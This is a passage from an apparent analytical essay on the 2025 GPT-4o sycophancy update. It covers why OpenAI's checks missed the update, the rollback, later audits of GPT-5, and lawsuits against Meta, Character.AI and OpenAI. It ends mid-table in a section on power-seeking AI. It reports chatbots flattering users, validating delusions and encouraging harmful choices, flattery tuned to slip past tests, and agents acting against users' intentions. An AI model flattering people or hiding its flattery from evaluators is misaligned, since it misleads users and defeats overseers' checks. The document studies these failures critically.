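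The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit from "voice", which means staying with an organization and pressing it to change. Voice is usually supposed to help correct a product that has got worse, but here it helped users keep GPT‑4o, whose tendency to flatter was part of what worried OpenAI. The company had presented GPT‑5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT‑4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and that this attachment is itself a safety concern.

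However, the campaign is weak evidence that users were attached to GPT‑4o because it flattered them. Lai studied posts from only 381 accounts, a tiny, self-selected share of ChatGPT users. Someone whose business depended on GPT‑4o had a good reason to complain about losing it without notice. Neither side measured whether the people who wanted it back were better or worse off for using it.

The users' success was also temporary, because the protest only delayed GPT‑4o's retirement, by about six months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the dispute through 61,846 posts up to March 2026. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, and this time did not bring it back.

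Wu concludes that users may not see a newer model as a replacement for the old one, and that developers should take this into account when they retire a model. That seems fair to users, but it also means that the more people rely on a model, the harder it is for a company to withdraw it, even with good reason.

### What still reaches people who have left

The Facebook experiment is the best evidence here that quitting an app ends much of its direct effect. Within four weeks of leaving, people were less polarized and felt somewhat better. This fits the earlier model, in which opinions recover once people cut down their use. But the experiment covered only one platform in one election season. Neither Cheng's experiments nor the studies of the GPT‑4o campaign measured how people fared after they stopped using a flattering chatbot.

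People cannot escape a product's indirect effects by no longer using it. In the campus study, 83 percent of the students who did not use TikTok would have paid something to have it switched off for everyone, as would 56 percent of those who did not use Instagram. Flattery can also affect people who don't use the product. When a chatbot persuades someone that he owes his sister no apology, she is harmed too, and she may never have used a chatbot.

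People sometimes extend this to a world run by a single superintelligence, where nobody could escape its effects by leaving. That claim is true by definition, so no study of users supports it or could refute it. If one system makes the decisions about everyone's food, medicine and laws, a person who refuses to speak to it still lives under those decisions. But the definition doesn't settle whether such a world will ever exist, or whether the system in charge would set aside somewhere for people to live without it.

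The campus study suggests one way to measure how far a real system has gone in that direction, which is to ask people who don't use a product what they would pay for everyone else to stop using it.

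## The GPT-4o case: how a failure was seen and reversed

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT‑4o excessively flattering, and it began withdrawing the update the following Monday. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from OpenAI and a later New York Times investigation.

### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a chat model. In the final stage, the model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included newer training data and changes to memory.

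Each of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of user ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

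OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, though they also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

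The company also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test was a weak independent check because it counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings was likely to do well on it.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the numbers looked good. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update and has since called that decision wrong.

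### Daily return and the staff who objected

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of the decision. For this article, the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and picked a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version called HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

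By then, the ChatGPT team treated users' return rate as an important measure. HH's training rewarded immediate approval, but HH beat the other candidates partly because of how it affected people's behavior over several days. Selection of this kind can favor long-term effects even when no model plans for them. The reporting doesn't show how much weight return rates had in the final choice, or whether HH would have won without them.

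The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If nobody had identified the problem, the company needed a better test, but if staff had identified it and been overruled, the company also needed to give them more power. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025) that the expert testers should have a veto unless somebody can change their minds. OpenAI has moved partway toward this by promising to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when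 the A/B test looks good.

### What caught it

Within days of the release, users were posting examples online. VentureBeat (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT told a user that a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. ChatGPT also praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces both versions, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator recovered. In the old version, OpenAI told the model to "match the user's vibe", and in the new one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the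 model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The update passed the formal checks, and people caught it because the flattery was crude. Even crude flattery can work for a while. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, admits that she enjoyed being told her material was "amazing" until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A user who rates a single reply may never ask that question. The pattern was probably easier to see on social media, where people could compare their conversations and see that ChatGPT praised everyone's ideas.

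Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more pessimistic. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT‑4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected AI to soon be capable of flattery so skillful that it would be hard to detect.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke made much the same argument in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, a day before OpenAI's first statement on the rollback. He said the model's flattery was too strong, at least for jaded engineers who knew AI well. He thought it plausible that the average user loved the validation, which would fit the A/B results. If he is right, OpenAI withdrew the update because of a vocal minority, and a model that flattered this minority more tactfully might have stayed.

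### Whether crude failures come first

A hopeful reply to Stewart is that crude failures come first, and developers learn from them what to measure. If models get better at flattery gradually, clumsy flattery will appear before skillful flattery, giving developers time to prepare. Much of what happened next supports this. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and outside researchers published a benchmark for less obvious flattery. According to VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*, the benchmark covers agreement with a user's unstated assumptions.

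But OpenAI could have learned before the incident that sycophancy was worth measuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The incident usefully gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but a company that uses an existing test only after public embarrassment will be slow to act on failures that don't embarrass it. Mowshowitz similarly objects that OpenAI tests for particular known problems rather than for worrying behavior in general, so a new test for sycophancy would do little to catch other kinds of failure.

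The order of events is also a problem for the hopeful reply. The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so during the crisis, complaining in a post preserved by the developer Simon Willison that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. The milder version came before the crude one, and people noticed it. Goedecke says they had been making fun of OpenAI's models for months, but this did not lead to a rollback.

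Subtle failures don't require very capable models. The small chatbot that learned to mistreat only its vulnerable users comes from experiments published in 2024, months before the GPT‑4o update.

### What the reversal depended on

OpenAI could undo the update in a few days because four conditions held:

1. OpenAI had kept an earlier version of the model and could put it back into service.
2. The model ran on servers that the company controlled, so OpenAI could replace it for everyone.
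3. The model did not resist. It answered messages and, as far as anyone has reported, did nothing to influence which version OpenAI ran.
4. The company was willing to act. The complaints were public and embarrassing, and going back one version was fairly cheap.

Software does not always meet the second condition. VentureBeat suggests that businesses may turn to open models that they run and adjust themselves, partly so a vendor can't change a model's behavior overnight. That independence would also prevent the vendor from withdrawing a harmful version, because each business would have to replace its own copy.

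OpenAI was also unwilling to go back further than GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, because that would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Restoring a stored version is practical only if the company can accept losing everything it has added since. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more improvements a developer builds on top of it, and the more it would lose by returning to the last sound version.

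Users can also make a model harder to withdraw. Few people could have built their work or emotional lives around HH in three days, but many had done so with GPT‑4o by the time OpenAI first tried to retire it that August. Their objections were enough to bring it back, without any resistance from the model.

### Undoing the model and undoing the harm

Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o changed what ChatGPT would say next, but it did nothing about the advice people had already received. When OpenAI announced the rollback, it said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one of them had stopped taking medication that weekend with the chatbot's encouragement, a better model on Tuesday would not have undone the decision, and it might not have mentioned the medication unless the user did.

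A company that wants to repair such harm has to find the people affected. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 how OpenAI had told users that the withdrawn model might have validated their doubts or urged them to act impulsively. A blog post reaches people who follow AI news, but someone who has come to believe he is a prophet may not realize that it applies to him.

The update may have affected people in ways that outlasted their conversations. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the number of "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" arriving in his inbox had risen at least tenfold, though he called this purely anecdotal. The people who sent these theories may have gone on believing them even after the update was reversed.

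The more serious cases also occurred outside that weekend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some families have since sued. The first signs came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. We can't tell from this count how many of these people would have become ill anyway. But the harm began before the HH update and continued after it, so the rollback cannot have removed its cause.

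OpenAI had missed the scale of these conversations partly because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress. When the company did analyze a sample of conversations after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show what caused those signs, but it does show how many troubled users a company can have without knowing it. The public noticed within a weekend that ChatGPT was praising silly business ideas, but its conversations with people who were losing touch with reality took months to come to light.

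### Sycophancy in the models that followed

The rollback didn't end the flattery. Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* reported little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites examples of ChatGPT flattering users as late as August 19, after the release of GPT‑5.

OpenAI had tried to train sycophancy out of GPT‑5, partly by giving it examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily and teaching it not to. The company reported that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent in its tests. Those tests used prompts designed to provoke flattery, so neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT flatters people in ordinary use.

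A lower score can also mean that the flattery has become harder to recognize. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Suppose a test catches 90 percent of crude flattery but only 10 percent of the subtle kind. The table shows what the test would find in 100 replies from an old model and from two possible successors.

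| Model | Crude flattery | Subtle flattery | Total | What the test finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15 | 5 | 20 | 14 |
| New model that flatters less | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| New model that flatters more subtly | 5 | 15 | 20 | 6 |

Both successors seem to have improved by more than half, but one of them flatters people as often as before. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's results don't show that GPT‑5 is like the third model. To tell the two successors apart, a developer would need to know how much subtle flattery its test misses, or measure the effect on users directly.

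*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), an independent audit, found a real improvement but not a complete fix. It tested how GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 respond to a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns and graded each reply for four kinds of good behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of bad behavior, such as praising the user or treating a delusion as true.

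In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT‑4o scored three times as high as GPT‑5 for bad behavior. GPT‑5 scored only slightly better on good behaviors and still showed more sycophancy than disagreement, but its behavior improved as a conversation went on. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT‑4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT‑5 did so increasingly as the user got worse.

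Kirgis and colleagues say that GPT‑5 averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. This doesn't mean that nearly every reply was flattering, because their score gives a strong instance up to three times the weight of a mild one, and a single reply can contain several. The study was also small, and pairs of human graders agreed only moderately. One conversation suggests that even good behavior can be limited. The simulated user finally agreed to seek help, then said they were in an ambulance and later at the hospital, apparently chatting throughout. GPT‑5 responded positively, as if this were normal.

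These results suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy when they try, but they also have reasons to stop trying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. The pressure that had favored HH was still there six months later, though this does not show that OpenAI made the model more flattering.

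In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Goedecke says he doesn't know whether the newest models are less sycophantic overall, but he increasingly suspects that they are getting better at flattering smart, neurotic office workers like himself. This is one user's impression, but we would expect to hear it if Stewart's prediction were coming true, and the people best placed to confirm that prediction would be the ones enjoying the flattery.

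### How much one case can carry

The GPT‑4o case shows that a company can notice a bad update and reverse it within days. We can't infer from it how often companies do this, because we hear only about the failures that somebody noticed.

OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. Suppose one company made one bad update out of five and catches every bad update, while another made five bad updates and had a one in five chance of catching each. The first company is certain to have exactly one rollback, and the second has a 41 percent chance of the same result (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴). One rollback is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely at the first company, so it shouldn't do much to convince us that OpenAI resembles that company if we had good reason to doubt it beforehand. Altman's admission that an earlier update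 was also too flattering is some evidence that OpenAI didn't catch everything.

A failure that nobody noticed would look much like a success. Before its release, HH did well in offline evaluations, A/B testers liked it, and more people came back each day, though a few expert testers felt uneasy. A version that was just as eager to please but more tactful would have had the same good results. If expert testers had felt uneasy about it too, staff would have remembered this as a false alarm. Nobody would have posted screenshots, and OpenAI would have had no reason to write an explanation.

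OpenAI could look for such cases by running its newer sycophancy tests on stored older models. It could also randomly give some users the old model and others the new one, then check weeks later which group's decisions had turned out better. Approval ratings don't measure how decisions turn out, and daily return rates may be misleading, since people who feel worse may come back more often.

Outsiders would find either check difficult. Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged outside verification. Researchers usually test models through the API, the connection that software developers use, because it is cheaper than typing into ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT‑4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT‑5 behaved somewhat better through the API. An audit that used only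 the API would therefore have exaggerated how much ChatGPT had improved.

The model can also change while researchers are studying it. In August 2025, the API version of GPT‑5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good on the scenarios that Kirgis and colleagues later used. When they repeated the test in early October, under the same model name, good behavior outweighed bad by a similar factor. The model had improved, but it could also have become worse without a change of name.

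## Lawsuits, regulators and the press: how fast outsiders correct a company

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o within days and without a court order. Corrections that courts or officials have to force take much longer. Usually somebody has to get hurt first, and then a journalist, relative or former employee has to make the injury public. A lawsuit may follow months later and run for years before the product changes.

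Most of the plaintiffs' claims in these cases are still allegations. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with the states without admitting wrongdoing, and no court has found the states' claims against OpenAI to be true.

### From leaked research to a settlement with Meta

As early as 2019, Facebook staff had found that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The Wall Street Journal published this internal research in September 2021. In October 2023, 42 attorneys general, the chief law officers of their states, sued Meta on the public's behalf.

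The case centered on engagement optimization. According to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023), the states alleged that Meta's algorithms pushed users down "rabbit holes" to maximize engagement, and that Meta knew its features were addictive to children while assuring the public they were safe.

A trial began nearly three years later, on August 18, 2026, in Oakland, California. On August 25, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*, Instagram's top executive faced questions about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teen safety. Meta settled the next day.

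Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
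- no display of the number of likes on minors' posts
- the option of a feed that no algorithm personalizes
- an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information, who can report to the attorneys general

The deal still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*).

These changes affect the product more than a fine would, but they leave much of it unchanged. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, who points out that infinite scroll remains. Teenagers keep the personalized feed unless they choose the other one. The auditor's recommendations are not binding, and the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see the data. EFF (2026), a civil liberties group, objects on privacy grounds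 that the remedy requires Meta to collect and keep more information about teenagers.

About $5 billion of the payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. If they do, Meta must also cut the daily limit to one hour. A technology law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) sees the deal as a 1 percent tax on Meta and a way to restrict its rivals. The clause also addresses a problem with suing one company at a time, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta's obligation to tighten the limit can lapse if a new app attracts five million teenagers for half an hour a day over four months.

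Other plaintiffs can still sue. In May 2026, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal case brought by a school district. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expected the next such case to reach trial in January 2027. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that the settlement sped up a framework for teen safety that lawmakers had sought for years but could not require.

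### The first chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She claimed that an emotionally intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to his death, as Business Standard recounts. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and several others on terms they did not disclose.

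On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chats for anyone under 18, starting November 24. The Kentucky Attorney General, who later sued the company, alleges that minors could still use a feature called Stories to set up explicit and romantic scenarios between bots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the case as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection laws.

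The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that long conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. OpenAI denies responsibility. The update that OpenAI later withdrew could not have contributed, because OpenAI released it two weeks after Raine died.

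Officials responded quickly to press coverage in the summer of 2025. In June, The New York Times reported on Eugene Torres and other people whose delusions ChatGPT had fed. On August 14, Reuters reported on internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children. Eleven days later, 44 attorneys general cited those rules in a letter to 12 AI companies. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes the letter as a warning. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children.

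California then passed one of the first laws written for companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also tell users they know are minors to take a break and remind them that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law regulates disclosure and certain replies, but it doesn't stop a company from training a chatbot on user approval or choosing the version that brings more people back each day.

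More private suits followed. Allan Brooks, who came out of his delusion with a second chatbot's help, alleges in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026, eleven months after her daughter Alice died by suicide. She alleges in Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT offered to "sit in the darkness" with Alice while her family did not know how badly she was suffering.

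### Ten states against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it was not, and that the memory feature drew users "further and further into engagement". Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation and wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Less than two weeks later, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that a group of states was investigating the company, which had just filed to go public.

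Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. They cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of emotion as evidence that the company works to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency.

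That allegation goes further than the known evidence. OpenAI released the April 2025 update over its own staff's objections, which partly supports the claim that it put engagement ahead of candor but doesn't show that anyone set out to make users dependent. A court may not need to decide whether anyone did, because a state can win a deception claim by proving that the company misled people about safety.

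Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23. The state wants the court to bar minors from using ChatGPT in Texas and to stop OpenAI from releasing new models there until an independent evaluator approves them, according to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*. OpenAI replied that it wants to work with Texas and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

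Private lawsuits have continued too. On October 27, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut down her epilepsy medication and hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

### Measuring the delay

The intervals below start at the event in the second column. For Meta, that event is the leak, because the harm to teenagers has no single date.

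| Case | Starting point | Lawsuit | Change or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and teenagers | September 2021, leaked research | October 2023, 42 states (25 months) | August 2026, settlement (59 months) |
| Character.AI, Sewell Setzer | February 2024, death | October 2024, his mother (8 months) | November 2025, end of open-ended chats for minors (21 months) |
| ChatGPT, Adam Raine | April 2025, death | August 2025, his parents (4 months) | Late 2025, optional parental controls (under 9 months) |
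| GPT‑4o update | April 2025, release | October 2026, eight states (18 months) | April 2025, OpenAI's own rollback (days); no court order |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026, break-in | October 2026, eight states (3 months) | No court order |

The 18 months in the fourth row is a rough measure, because the eight states are suing over much more than one update, and Florida and private plaintiffs sued sooner.

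AI systems changed a great deal in that time. METR's estimate implies that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months, or about 18-fold using exact dates and METR's unrounded figure. METR's margin of error gives a range of 11-fold to 36-fold.

The task-length comparison shows only how much the technology can change between an event and a lawsuit about it. An agent that can finish a longer programming job isn't necessarily better at misleading a judge or avoiding an order.

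Filing a lawsuit is also only the start of correcting a company. Meta settled 34 months after the states sued. If the eight suits against OpenAI take as long, they will end in August 2029. If the trend continues, there will have been another 8.5 doublings by then, a rise of about 360-fold. The trend may not continue, and the suits may settle sooner.

### What outside intervention needs

Courts need evidence that people can read. Chatbots provide this better than feeds do, because a conversation leaves a transcript. Florida opened a separate criminal investigation after prosecutors read the chat logs of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General. But transcripts mostly belong to the user or the company, and officials may have to demand any they don't already have. In August 2026 Alabama issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding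 demand for information, over the Hugging Face break-in. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the subpoena about six weeks after the break-in. A subpoena can't produce a measurement that nobody took, so an auditor with access to raw data could matter more than the fine.

Correction also depends on somebody complaining. Brooks recovered and could describe what had happened to him, but parents had to sue in place of Raine, Setzer, Carrier and Wan. Private lawsuits therefore tend to concern deaths and breakdowns, which relatives notice. The people in Cheng's experiments who became less willing to apologize had no reason to sue, and the vulnerable users in the training experiments were pleased with the chatbot that mistreated them. Attorneys general can partly fill this gap because they can sue over harm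 spread across a population. The states mention damage to critical thinking, but their main examples are still suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice.

The threat of a lawsuit puts pressure on a company that has something to lose. The states argued that penalties against Meta could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and bad publicity during a trial can hurt a company before any verdict. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares, so it has investors to reassure. A group that had released an open model and then dissolved would have no assets for a court to take.

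Finally, the officials have to be independent of the company. Attorneys general from both parties are suing OpenAI in separate state courts, and there are so many that the company would find it hard to win them all over. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said, "We are not going to hold our breath" for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Congress could still weaken this protection, for example through the proposed moratorium on state AI laws that 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose in November 2025.

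Courts, prosecutors and reporters can change a model only by putting pressure on the company that trains it. A judge can order OpenAI to make ChatGPT stop discouraging teenagers from confiding in their parents, but OpenAI's engineers still have to find a way to train that behavior out. OpenAI had already tried to remove sycophancy and only reduced it. If nobody knows how to remove a behavior, a judge can still punish the company for failing, which gives it a reason to try harder or withdraw the product but doesn't give its engineers a method that works.

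### Learning from social media, or arriving late

King takes the Meta settlement as a sign that institutions learn. She told Bansal and Hendrix it puts AI developers on notice that they won't have "5-7 years" to work out how to treat children. The dates partly support her. The states sued Meta two years after Facebook's research leaked, while Florida sued OpenAI one year after the Times published its report on Torres. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on August 3, 2026, only three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

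The states have also reused approaches that worked. Like the case against Meta, the suits against OpenAI combine claims about deceptive safety promises with claims about children's data. When Texas announced its suit, it repeated a passage from Florida's complaint almost word for word. Reuse saves time, but it also means that suits from ten states are not ten independent findings that OpenAI did wrong.

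Some of the extra speed may come from better evidence rather than from learning. A parent who finds a transcript in which a chatbot discusses suicide with her child can take it to a lawyer, while a parent whose child scrolled through a feed for three years has no equivalent document and has to show what thousands of separate videos did. If so, a later technology that produced worse evidence could slow the courts down again.

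The less hopeful reading is that legal action keeps coming after the product has changed. OpenAI had retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT eight months before the eight states sued. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that everything in the states' complaints may date from before then. OpenAI responded to Wan's parents that their daughter used an older version, and companies will be able to give the same answer in almost any case about a product that changes every few months.

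Saying that the harm involved an old version isn't a complete defense, though, because a court order binds the company and can cover whatever OpenAI sells next. The states also say it is far from clear that the current ChatGPT is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended. OpenAI disputes the group's methods and says some tests may have been run before the parental controls were fully active.

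The products may also have changed because outsiders were already pressing. Character.AI removed open-ended chats for minors a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls within months of the Raine suit, and its teen version two months after Florida's suit. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* lists other changes since late 2025, including break reminders and a system that guesses which users are minors. If lawsuits prompted these steps, counting the months to a verdict makes outside intervention look slower than it is. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI's own research on distressed users would have given it reasons to act anyway.

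I expect this kind of pressure to work best on the harms that plaintiffs name. Companies have added crisis hotlines, age checks and parental controls in response to stories about children and suicide. They have made no comparable set of changes to address flattery that makes an adult slightly more stubborn.

### Asking a court to act before the harm

In the October suits, at least one state asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models that can improve themselves, which do not exist yet, until it has additional safeguards. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes the request to Arkansas, while Geo News (2026) attributes it to the states collectively and says OpenAI would first have to ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

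Within five months, states went from suing over what ChatGPT told its users to asking a court to limit what OpenAI may build. Florida had not asked for such limits in June. The break-in at Hugging Face happened after that, and the states that later asked for limits cite it as evidence that OpenAI's agents can act against their users' intentions. Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

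The request avoids the delay in the table because it could take effect before the kind of system it restricts has hurt anyone. But it would be hard to enforce. A judge can check whether a company has hidden the like counts on teenagers' posts, but there is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values, and OpenAI's own tests missed sycophancy, a much simpler fault. The states would also have to persuade a court that laws against deceiving consumers or creating public nuisances apply to research on a product nobody has bought.

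Texas's proposal is easier to apply, since an evaluator would review each model before its release to Texans. But it would not have prevented the July break-in, because the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. Arkansas's request could apply to such a model while it was still inside the company. Either order would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could continue as before unless they faced similar orders or a law that covered them all.

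## Arguments about a far more capable system: which protections would go and which might last

Anyone who compares a superintelligence with a social media feed or a flattering chatbot has to guess how it will differ from today's systems. A court that restricts a model before anyone has built it has to make the same guess. No experiment can yet show which guess is right, and much of the disagreement is about why today's systems don't do more harm.

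A chatbot might let a user go because it can't work out how to keep him, because it controls nothing he needs, or because it isn't trying to keep him. Greater ability by itself removes only the first of these protections. The system would still have to gain power over its surroundings, and its motives would still depend on its training.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) likewise explains power-seeking by an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances. He gives the example of hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement works well enough even if Bob isn't honest, because he has no access to the company bank account and would risk punishment if he stole. But if Bob became a much better hacker, he might get into the account without anyone's permission.

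An agent can turn its ability into power, but it has to act to do so, and people can make that harder.

### What each protection rests on

The table sorts the four protections on these lines. The fourth takes two rows, because seeing a failure and undoing it require different things.

| Protection | What it rests on today | What would remove it | What might preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system plans little | Ability, and training that seldom rewards keeping a user | Better planning, combined with rewards for long-term results | Training on one step at a time; systems built for narrow tasks |
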